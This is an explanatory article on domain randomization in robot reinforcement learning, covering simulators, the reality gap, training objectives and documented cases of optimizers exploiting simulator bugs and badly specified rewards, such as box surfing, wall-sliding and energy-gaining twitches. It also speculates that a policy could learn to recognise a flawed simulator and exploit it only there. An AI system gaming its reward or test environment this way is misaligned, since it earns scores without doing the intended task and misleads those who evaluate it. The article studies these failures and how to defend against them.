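# Domain randomization across simulators as a defense against exploiting simulator errors

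## What is domain randomization, and what problem does it address?

Domain randomization is a method for training robot controllers in simulation. Engineers train a single controller on many simulators with randomly chosen properties. One simulator may have a slippery floor and a heavy robot, and another may have a rough floor and weak motors. The controller has to work across all of them. Roboticists adopted the method because a controller that does well in one carefully built simulator often fails on the real robot, and because some controllers do well in a simulator only because of its errors.

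### What a simulator computes

A simulator is a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings change after each action. Its physics engine, such as the widely used MuJoCo, PhysX or Bullet, computes motion and contact. The engine advances time in small steps, each starting from the current joint positions and velocities and the current motor commands. *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides a step into three stages. Collision detection finds which bodies touch and where. Contact resolution computes the forces at those points, which must stop bodies from passing through each other and obey a law of friction. Time integration then updates the positions and velocities.

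In MuJoCo's *Computation*, the mathematical chapter of that engine's documentation, one equation of motion ties the stages together:

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $v$ is the vector of joint velocities and $\dot v$ the acceleration, $M$ is the inertia, and $c$ collects gravity and the forces that come from rotation. The term $\tau$ covers motors, springs and outside pushes, while $f$ holds the forces from contacts and other constraints, which $J^{T}$ converts into forces at the joints. Once the engine has found $f$, it solves for the acceleration and updates velocity and position over a step of length $h$. In the simplest standard scheme this means

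$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,\dot v_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

where $q$ is the vector of joint positions. Every ingredient can be wrong. $M$ depends on masses that someone has to measure, $f$ depends on a friction coefficient and on the engine's rule for contact, and the update treats the acceleration as constant for the whole step. A smaller $h$ shrinks that last error but slows the program down.

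### How a policy learns, and why it learns in simulation

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. To learn to gallop, the policy received the body's tilt and rate of rotation and the eight motor angles, and it output a desired position for each leg. After every action, the simulator returned a reward equal to the distance covered in the desired direction minus a penalty for energy use. An episode lasted at most 1,000 actions, about six seconds, and ended early if the robot lost its balance. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

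The learning algorithm runs a batch of episodes with some randomness in the actions, then adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely. Tan and colleagues repeated this for up to seven million simulated steps, without providing a template for the gallop. The algorithm keeps whatever raises the return, which makes the method effective but can also lead it to exploit errors in the simulator.

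Learning to walk by trial and error takes many trials. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a typical recent set-up for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The physics engine, PhysX, simulates motion in steps of 5 milliseconds, the policy acts 50 times a second, and 1,024 copies of the robot run in parallel. Training uses about 369 million actions, which would take one physical robot 85 days of nonstop walking. Each fall could also damage a physical robot, and somebody would have to stand it up again. Simulation avoids both problems. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid walking policies in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, then ran them on real robots. Collecting experience on physical robots is far slower. He and Xu (2026), in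 *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, cite one project, RT-1, that needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations.

### The reality gap: parametric and structural error

The reality gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on the real robot. If $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the simulator and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ is its expected return on the robot, the gap is $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, however, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) call this quantity the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. The distinction matters because a simulator can be wrong in ways that don't affect a given policy, so a policy can transfer successfully even though no simulator copies the world exactly.

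A simulator of the Minitaur robot can be wrong in two ways. The first is a parametric error, which is a wrong value for a quantity that the simulator represents. For example, Bullet, the engine that Tan and colleagues used, has a setting for the friction coefficient between foot and floor. For rubber feet on various carpets, the true value typically lies between 0.5 and 1.25. An engineer who enters 1.25 for a carpet whose coefficient is 0.5 will get a policy that relies on grip the real floor does not provide. Measurement can in principle find the correct value, and fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements of the real robot is called system identification.

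The other error is that Bullet had no delay between a motor command and the sensor report of its effect. On the real Minitaur, this delay was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds. A policy that balances using outdated information corrects too late and too much, so the robot begins to sway and eventually falls. This is a structural error, meaning that the simulator omits an effect or computes it by a wrong rule, and no setting of parameters such as friction or mass can correct it. When Tan and colleagues ran a policy from the unmodified simulator, which lacked the delay and also idealized the motors, the real robot fell immediately.

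A structural error becomes a parametric one once somebody notices it and writes the code to simulate it. Tan and colleagues, for example, added the delay to their simulator by feeding the policy old measurements, and could then measure and vary it like any other parameter. The errors that remain structural are therefore mostly those that nobody has noticed or that take too much computation to simulate. He and Xu judge that "the hardest errors are structural". Shi, in the lecture slides *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, calls the two kinds parametric and non-parametric mismatch, and gives complex aerodynamics and the behavior of tires as examples of the latter. Aljalbout and colleagues add the drop in battery voltage under load, heat in the motors, and wear. For legged robots, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) names the motors as a dominant source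 of modeling error.

### The domain randomization objective

Training a policy in simulation also searches for simulator errors that raise its score. The return in simulation equals the real return plus an error, and an algorithm that maximizes the sum will raise the error as readily as the real return. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can score very well in simulation by abusing modeling inaccuracies and corner cases. Behavior that scores well only because the simulator is wrong is a simulator exploit. Exploits differ from chance failures caused by an inaccurate model because a stronger optimizer is better at finding them.

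Domain randomization changes what the algorithm maximizes. Let $\xi$ stand for the settings of a simulator, such as masses, friction and delays, and let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the policy network. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes $\xi$ and maximizes the expected return

$$J(\theta,\xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the randomized objective by putting a second average around the first:

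$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

The distribution $p(\xi)$ describes the family of simulators, and engineers usually choose it by hand. The program draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each episode and updates a single policy on the episode's results. Tan and colleagues drew friction from 0.5 to 1.25, body mass from 80% to 120% of the measured value, and delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with 4,096 simulated humanoids at once, then runs the policy on the real robot with no further training (zero-shot transfer).

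Averaging returns across simulators can defeat an exploit. Suppose an ordinary gait earns a return of 10 in every simulator. A lunging gait earns 30 where friction exceeds 1.2 and nothing elsewhere, because the robot slips and falls. The real carpet has a friction of 0.7. Training on one simulator with friction set to 1.25 will produce the lunge. If friction instead varies uniformly from 0.5 to 1.25, the lunge works in only one simulator in fifteen and its average return drops to 2, so training favors the ordinary gait.

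Randomizing friction fails to rule out the lunge in two variations of the example. In the first, the lunge needs a friction of only 0.9. It then succeeds in nearly half of the simulators and averages 14, so training selects it even though it still fails on the real carpet. Averaging protects against behavior that succeeds in only a few simulators, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected behavior works in any particular one. In the second, the lunge depends on instant motor response, and every simulator in the set has instant motors. The lunge then earns 30 in all of them, however much friction varies. An error that every simulator in the training set has is a shared error, and the training objective can't penalize behavior for exploiting it.

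### What to vary

Visual randomization changes what the robot's cameras see by varying colors, textures, lighting and camera position. Dynamics randomization changes what the robot's actions do by varying mass, friction, motor strength or delay. Peng and colleagues extended the method to these quantities in 2018. Visual randomization can keep a policy from relying on quirks of the rendered images, but only varying the physics can counter an exploit of the physics, such as the lunge above.

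Domain randomization can vary the parameters of one engine or use several engines. Changing parameters does not change an engine's rules, and engines' rules differ mainly in how they resolve contact. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) assumes that the three simulators it compares compute contact-free motion identically, and concentrates on their different strategies for modeling impacts. Each strategy has its own side effects. In MuJoCo, for instance, an object can begin to slide only if it also moves slightly away from the surface. According to the MuJoCo documentation, such effects are numerically small, and soft materials behave in a similar way. Still, the effect follows from the form of the contact rule, so changing the friction coefficient does not remove it. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) surveys such simplifications engine by engine and finds that some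 common ones "can severely widen the reality gap".

Simulators built on one engine share all of that engine's structural errors, except any that the engineers have patched. Adding simulators built on a second engine with a different contact rule can limit some of those errors to part of the set, but all the simulators still share any assumptions common to both engines. For example, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion*, most existing simulators treat contact as rigid, whereas real surfaces always deform a little.

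### Origin of the method

In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics, who bred controllers by selection and mutation, were already adding random noise to simulated sensors and motors for this purpose. The name "domain randomization" and much of the technique's popularity came later, from Tobin, Fong and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They hypothesized that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look to the network like one more variation.

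In one test of domain randomization, neural networks learned to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They were trained on simulated images that were not designed to look realistic. Each image had random colors or patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly displaced camera, and up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. On 480 real webcam images, the resulting detectors located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. A robot arm that used two of the best detectors picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, including some in heavy clutter.

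The result was striking for a network that could learn the task without any real images, but it bears only indirectly on exploits. The detector learned from labeled examples and took no actions during training, so it had no opportunity to find and exploit flaws in the physics. A gap between simulation and reality also remained, with an error of 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, a third or less of the error on real ones. Tobin and colleagues credited earlier work in which policies did act, including Sadeghi and Levine's, which flew a quadrotor with a policy trained in randomized virtual buildings.

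### From simulators to world models

A simulator is one kind of world model, meaning any model that predicts the consequences of actions, whether written by hand or learned from data. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys only learned models, which may predict only a compressed internal state and never produce a full picture of the scene. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, uses the broader sense. It defines a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set with one member is an ordinary probabilistic simulator. A larger set can express doubt about which prediction is right, much as a family of randomized simulators does, although domain randomization also assigns each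 member a probability.

A system can learn a policy from a world model's simulated experience and then act without the model, as the robots above do, or it can consult the model each time it acts and choose the plan with the best predicted outcome. Wang and colleagues note that a policy learned the first way can retain the model's biases. They also note that optimizing against a learned model can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, a hazard roboticists know from physics engines. Roboticists have long tried to prevent this by training on varied simulations, and they can check the results on physical machines. Those results bear on whether training on many wrong models stops an optimizer from exploiting the errors of any one.

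## Which simulator errors have optimizers exploited?

Most documented simulator exploits used structural errors, such as a crude rule for advancing time, a fault in the collision code, or a force with no physical source. Few used wrong values for friction or mass. Many of the cases are in two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) contains stories from evolutionary computation, in which a program mutates and recombines the best-scoring designs over many generations. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds stories from reinforcement learning and other branches of machine learning.

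### Exploiting a simulator and exploiting a reward

Both collections also include behavior that exploits a badly written reward in a simulator that works correctly. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together, building the creatures from connected blocks. He scored walking by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel farther. A real tower would fall in the same way and earn about the same score. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

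The falling tower therefore exploits the reward, not a simulator error. Varying the simulators doesn't prevent this, because towers fall in all of them, but a better reward can. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as any behavior that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This includes exploiting either the reward or a simulator error, so we can't tell from the paper's roughly 60 examples how many involved simulator errors.

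Some cases are hard to classify as simulator exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose trainers removed the rule that ended an episode when its torso dropped too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues list this under weaknesses of the environment, but the removed rule was part of the task, and their account gives no evidence of an error in the physics. If a real humanoid could move the same way, the behavior is not a simulator exploit.

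### Energy from coarse time steps

Sims also evolved swimming creatures. The first version of the simulator computed motion in time steps with the Euler method, the simplest way to do so. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures evolved to gain energy from the errors in these steps by twitching small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A weight on a spring shows how this happens. Let $x$ be its distance from the center and $v$ its velocity. The spring pulls it back with acceleration $-\omega^2 x$, where a larger $\omega$ means a faster oscillation. A joint whose motor pulls it toward a target angle behaves in much the same way. The Euler method takes the velocity and the pull at the start of a step of length $h$ and holds both constant until the end:

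$$x_{t+h} = x_t + h\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+h} = v_t - h\,\omega^2 x_t$$

As the weight moves outward, the true pull grows during the step, but the program keeps applying the weaker pull from the start. The weight slows down too little and travels too far. On the way back, the true pull weakens during the step while the program keeps applying the stronger one, so the weight speeds up too much. Both errors add energy. For a weight of unit mass the energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and substituting the two update rules gives

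$$E_{t+h} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_t$$

With steps of one millisecond, a part that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy every second, while one that swings ten times per second multiplies its energy by about 51 in the same time. Water resistance drains energy, so slow strokes gain nothing overall, but a fast enough twitch can gain more than it loses. Small parts are well suited to this because their low inertia lets them reverse direction quickly.

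A better integrator fixed the problem. Sims's published system used a Runge-Kutta method, which computes the forces several times within each step, estimates the error and adapts the step length. Even the simple scheme shown earlier, which uses the new velocity to update the position, avoids the steady gain as long as the steps are short compared with the oscillation. Randomizing the step length would have been a weak defense, because the factor $1 + h^2\omega^2$ is greater than 1 for every step length $h$, so twitching would have produced some free energy in every simulator in the set.

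Long time steps can also create energy where a body meets the ground. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from cells, and their simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have just a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected any contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

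To see how much energy such a push can supply, suppose a 100-gram body hits the floor at 1 meter per second, carrying 0.05 joules. In a 10-millisecond step, it can sink 1 centimeter into the floor. If the engine pushes intruding bodies out with a virtual spring of 10,000 newtons per meter, the spring holds 0.5 joules at that depth, ten times the body's original energy. A real body would have to use its own energy to compress the spring, so it would stop well before reaching that depth.

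In the original simulation by Cheney's team, a robot's size set the length of the time step, so selection for speed also favored sizes that made the simulation inaccurate. The team responded by raising the minimum robot size, increasing the damping at the ground and changing how the time step was calculated.

### Bugs in collision and force calculations

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code. When the corners of two of a creature's body parts met in a certain way, the program threw the whole creature into the air. In reality, two parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so a creature can't lift itself by hitting itself. The faulty code must have left those forces unbalanced. After Sims patched the bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still links to a video of "bloopers"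 that shows some of the exploits.

A similar bug affected NERO, a video game released in 2005 in which players train teams of robots. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the game's engine, Torque. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

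In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring an aircraft to a stop on a carrier by adjusting the pressure on a braking cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Almost immediately, the program produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. The evolved controllers were exploiting an overflow error in the simulator. They created forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress. On a real carrier, the controller with the best score would have applied an enormous force.

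Feldt noticed the bug because the scores were too good too soon, but in a more recent case the scores looked normal. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a university researcher's blog post, describes a student who evolved a virtual soft robot. The best score rose over the generations and then leveled off, as it does in a successful run. The supervisor knew that the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away.

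### Hide-and-seek and a force with no source

The best-known exploits in reinforcement learning come from a game of hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents in MuJoCo for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). At each time step, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. The agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place.

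In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes after about 25 million episodes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The researchers had expected the contest to end with the locked ramps, and Quanta Magazine reported that they had not anticipated this "box surfing."

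The simulator mistakenly let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it. A person standing on a box cannot do this, because their feet push the box backward exactly as hard as the box pushes their feet forward. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

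Randomizing the number of agents and boxes and the layout of rooms and walls in each episode did not prevent box surfing, because every episode used the same flawed movement rule. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variety, fewer of the six stages of strategy appeared. Box surfing also took more than three times as much training to appear as the ramp defense did, so researchers who had stopped earlier might have concluded that the simulator had no such weakness.

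The agents also exploited MuJoCo's contact physics. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them upward, according to captions from OpenAI's blog post on the project that Packt Hub reproduced. OpenAI wrote in the post that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

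In another trick, less related to physics, hiders could run away forever while holding an object in front of them, because the floor in early versions had no edge. The team added a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders would always win by running away, but according to the original captions this happened in rare cases.

### Wall-sliding in Habitat: an exploit with a measured cost

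Unlike the earlier examples, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) includes a real robot. It compares the robot's performance with results in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors for training robots to navigate. The robot has to reach a given point using its camera. It can turn, move forward 25 centimeters or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimeters of the goal. A second score, SPL (success weighted by path length), gives more credit to shorter routes.

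When a simulated robot hit a wall in the Habitat simulator, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. The simulator measured the length of that move as a straight line from start to end, even where the line passed through the wall. Policies learned to cut corners by pushing into obstacles, and some of their measured routes were shorter than the shortest possible path. The real robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, stops when its bumper touches something.

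Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room in 3D and built a copy of it in Habitat. They ran nine trained policies through the same routes in both places, 810 runs in total, and computed the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine policies. A correlation near 1 means that policies with better scores in simulation also score better on the robot, while near 0 the simulated scores don't predict the real ones. They then repeated the comparison with the same policies after switching sliding off in the test simulator.

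| Comparison across nine policies | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of simulated and real success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of simulated and real SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies (out of 36) whose SPL order reversed on the robot | 9 | 5 |

With sliding on, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, but their success on the robot varied widely, so simulated success rates no longer distinguished good policies from bad ones. The exact figures warrant some caution because they come from nine policies in one room, and the researchers chose the setting that gave the highest correlation on those same data.

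The study gives much weaker evidence that training with sliding made the real robot worse. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Yet the three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the six trained without it. The groups also differed in that only the policies trained without sliding had been trained with random errors in their movements. The best policy, with an SPL of 0.74, was trained without sliding.

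The test room may explain part of this result. It held only a few cardboard obstacles, so relying on sliding had little chance to hurt a policy there. The sliding-trained policies did rely on it more. In simulated homes full of furniture, switching sliding off lowered their average SPL by 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the others. The study showed more clearly that sliding made the simulator a worse test.

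Outside Habitat, sliding was on by default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and Kadian and colleagues also found it in Gibson and AI2-THOR. Sliding gives human players smooth control, which helps explain why separate teams adopted it. Training one policy on all five simulators would have left the exploit in place unless someone had changed that setting.

Reported correlations are higher for newer simulators. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real picking tasks, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 across four kinds of policy and three tasks. The policies in *WorldComposer* normally learn by imitating demonstrations, not by maximizing a score over millions of episodes in the simulator, so they have little opportunity to find its errors. The correlation could be lower for policies trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator.

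### How common exploits are, and which ones reached hardware

These collections show that exploits happen with many algorithms and engines, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked mailing lists for stories, received 90 and published 32 as "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues chose 26, of which 16 were new firsthand accounts. Both groups looked for surprising stories and neither counted the training runs in which nothing strange happened, so exploits seem more frequent than they are.

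Other biases work in the opposite direction, because some exploits are hard to notice. A robot that flies away is easy to spot on video, but a gait that gains a tenth of its speed from a contact error looks like a good gait. Exploits of parametric errors are especially likely to go unrecorded. If a policy relies on simulated friction that is slightly too high and the real robot slips, engineers will probably record a failed transfer rather than an exploit, and correct the friction. The near absence of such cases from the collections is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

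Researchers can also look for simulator errors without waiting for an optimizer to find them. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, test whether physically conserved quantities, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum, stay constant in a simulator. With noise-free measurements, their method located all fifteen faults they had planted. They then compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven common training environments and found no sign that the physics had changed. They did find accumulating integration error in Acrobot, a simulated double pendulum, and an outdated position reading in Reacher, a simulated arm. They did not test whether any policy has exploited these two errors.

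Of the simulator exploits described here, only wall-sliding was tested on a physical robot. The 2026 flying robot existed only in simulation, as did the game-playing policy in Dharna and colleagues' collection that exploited a learned world model. Testing the most blatant exploits on hardware would add little, since no real machine can gain energy by twitching or lift itself by hitting itself. Hardware tests matter more for subtle exploits, where they are the only way to measure how much of a policy's simulated performance carries over to a real robot.

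Optimizers can exploit real hardware too. Lehman and colleagues recount how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. The physics was real, but the circuit had evolved under only one set of conditions. Evolving it on several chips at several temperatures would have made those quirks useless, and engineers train a policy on many simulators for the same reason.

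## How is a policy trained on a family of simulators?

Engineers who train a policy on randomized simulators have to choose which quantities to vary, whether to give the policy memory, and how to combine its scores from different simulators into one objective. Each choice affects whether training rewards an exploit.

### The training loop

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a policy to push a puck to a target on a table with a seven-jointed robot arm. About 25 times a second, the policy received 52 numbers, including the arm's joint angles and the puck's position and speed, and output a change in the target angle of each joint. The reward was 0 while the puck lay within 7 centimeters of the target and −1 otherwise. Training in MuJoCo repeated these steps:

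1. The program draws a target position and a set of values for 95 physical parameters.
2. The current policy controls the simulated arm for 100 actions, or about four seconds.
3. The program computes the reward for each action and stores the episode together with its parameter values.
4. The learning algorithm takes a batch of 128 stored episodes and adjusts the network's weights toward actions with higher estimated returns.
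5. The program starts again with a new draw.

Each policy needed about 8,000 updates, which took eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

The ranges were wide, with the mass of each arm segment varying from a quarter to four times its default and the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default. The puck weighed 100 to 400 grams, its friction coefficient ran from 0.1 to 5, and the table's height varied by 4 centimeters. Peng and colleagues also varied how strongly the motors corrected errors in joint angle and added noise to every sensor reading. They used a simple model of delay in the real controller, lengthening the 40-millisecond interval between actions by a random amount that averaged 1 to 8 milliseconds.

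The noise and the interval changed at every action, but masses, friction and the other physical properties stayed fixed until the episode ended. Muratore and colleagues describe this as the most common practice, though one without a rigorous theoretical justification. Changing everything at every step can create artificial motion. For example, if the cubes in a stack suddenly change size, they overlap or lose contact, and the engine pushes them apart or lets them fall.

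Two additions made the learning practical. Early in training the puck almost never reaches the target, so nearly every reward is −1 and the policy learns little. Peng and colleagues therefore relabeled many failed episodes as if the puck's final position had been the target. They also trained a second network to estimate returns and gave it the simulator's true parameters, so it could distinguish a low return caused by a heavy puck from one caused by a bad action. The policy never received these parameters, because they were unavailable on the real robot.

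### Results on the real arm

Peng and colleagues compared four policies in randomized simulators and, without further training, on the real arm. They had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently under the same commands.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
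| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last 8 readings and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Eight of twelve trials succeeded with randomization, compared with none of ten without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of learned memory is less certain, because with so few trials the gap between 89% and 67% or 70% could be due to chance.

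Further tests showed which variations mattered. The policy with memory succeeded in only 29% of real trials when training used a fixed interval between actions, and in 25% when training left out sensor noise. Fixing the puck's friction lowered success to 48%, and fixing the arm's masses lowered it to 64%. The two variations that mattered most were irregular timing and imperfect sensors, which an idealized simulator omits. Somebody had to add these effects to the simulator before they could be randomized, as Tan and colleagues had done with the Minitaur's delay.

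Peng and colleagues also tested the policy on a change they had not simulated. They attached a packet of chips to the underside of the real puck, which altered its friction and its contact with the table, and the success rate stayed at 91%.

### One behavior for all simulators, or a different one for each

A policy without memory chooses each action from the current sensor readings alone, so it needs a single behavior cautious enough to work in every simulator. Suppose a robot has to speed up without slipping on floors whose friction coefficient ranges from 0.5 to 1.25. Friction limits its acceleration to the coefficient times gravity, which is 4.9 meters per second squared on the slipperiest floor and 12.3 on the roughest. If the robot can't tell the floors apart, it has to stay below 4.9 on all of them. A policy with memory can push off gently, compare the resulting motion with its commands,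 and then accelerate as hard as that floor allows.

For some families of simulators, a simple controller without memory can't work at all. Imagine a cart at distance $x$ from its goal, with a motor that may have its wires reversed:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad b = 1 \text{ or } -1$$

A controller that pushes in proportion to the distance, $u_t = -k\,x_t$, multiplies the distance by $1 - bk$ at every step. With $k = 0.5$, the distance halves at each step if $b = 1$ but grows by half if $b = -1$, and no value of $k$ works for both. A controller that remembers its last push and the result can determine the sign of $b$ after one step. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) argues for memory using collections of systems, like this pair, that no fixed linear rule can stabilize together. The theory in *Understanding Domain Randomization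 for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and Jin, 2021) also emphasizes memory.

Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past readings and actions from each step to the next. Training shaped this summary to contain whatever raised the return, so the policy performed a kind of implicit system identification without being trained explicitly to estimate friction or mass. An alternative is to train a separate network to predict the parameters and pass its estimates to the policy. Engineers must then list the relevant parameters in advance, and Peng and colleagues objected that the real world may not fit the list.

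Later methods use the same idea. He and Xu describe teacher–student training, in which a teacher policy learns with access to the true terrain and a student policy then learns to imitate it from the robot's recent joint and body measurements. Rapid motor adaptation compresses the simulator's parameters into a short code and trains a module to reconstruct that code from recent motion. The reconstruction takes a fraction of a second on a real four-legged robot.

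Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, give two reasons why adaptation can fail when a robot meets conditions unlike those in training. The policy may estimate the conditions wrongly from unfamiliar readings, or it may estimate them correctly and still choose the wrong action. In one test, they trained a simulated one-legged hopper in a physics engine called DART and tested it in another, MuJoCo. A policy that received its last ten observations failed to transfer, even with some additional training in MuJoCo. They did better with a policy that took the simulator's parameters as an input. In MuJoCo, they tried different values of that input and kept the one that scored best. This worked when training had varied five or ten parameters, but failed when it had varied only two.

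Memory also makes a new kind of exploit possible. A policy that can infer the floor's friction can also infer that it is in a simulator with a particular error, and use an exploit only in that simulator. None of the documented exploits is a case of this, but there is evidence that policies learn to recognize their environment when doing so helps. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) trained policies on a mixture of demonstrations from two environments, one of which stood in for the real world. The good policies learned to tell the two apart, because the differing physics required different actions. Making the environments look identical hurt performance, and adding an explicit label for the environment restored it. These policies imitated demonstrations and had no score to maximize, so their training did not reward finding simulator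 errors.

In 2020, Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for a four-legged robot, giving the policy an encoding of the simulator's parameters. According to Muratore and colleagues, the policy tended to depend too much on this encoding, which made it brittle. Peng's team therefore limited how much information the encoding could carry. This limit makes it harder for a policy to identify a particular simulator, but it also leaves the policy less information to use in adapting.

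### Average, tail and worst-case objectives

The randomized objective defined earlier averages the expected return $J(\theta,\xi)$ over the whole family of simulators. Two alternatives count only the bad outcomes:

$$J_{\epsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\,\big|\,J(\theta,\xi)\le Q_\epsilon(\theta)\big]$$

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \min_{\xi} J(\theta,\xi)$$

The tail objective, $J_\epsilon$, is the average return over the fraction $\epsilon$ of simulators in which the policy does worst, and $Q_\epsilon(\theta)$ is the cutoff return for this fraction. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk. Setting $\epsilon = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and shrinking $\epsilon$ toward zero approaches the worst case.

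The choice matters most when an exploit earns a very large reward. Suppose there are ten equally likely simulators, and an ordinary gait earns 10 in each. An exploit earns 200 in one simulator, where an error supplies free energy, and nothing in the other nine. A policy with memory can also use the exploit in the faulty simulator and walk normally in the others.

| Objective | Ordinary gait | Exploit everywhere | Exploit only where it works |
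|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten | 10 | 20 | 29 |
| Average over the worst 20% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Worst simulator | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Maximizing the average reward favors the exploit over the ordinary gait whenever the exploit yields more than 100 in the one simulator where it works. Under the tail and worst-case objectives, the exploit scores below the gait however much it yields there. Limiting the reward is another safeguard. If no episode could yield more than 50, the exploit would average 5, less than the ordinary gait. The pushing task had such a limit because no action could yield more than 0, so success in one simulator could not make up for failure in nine.

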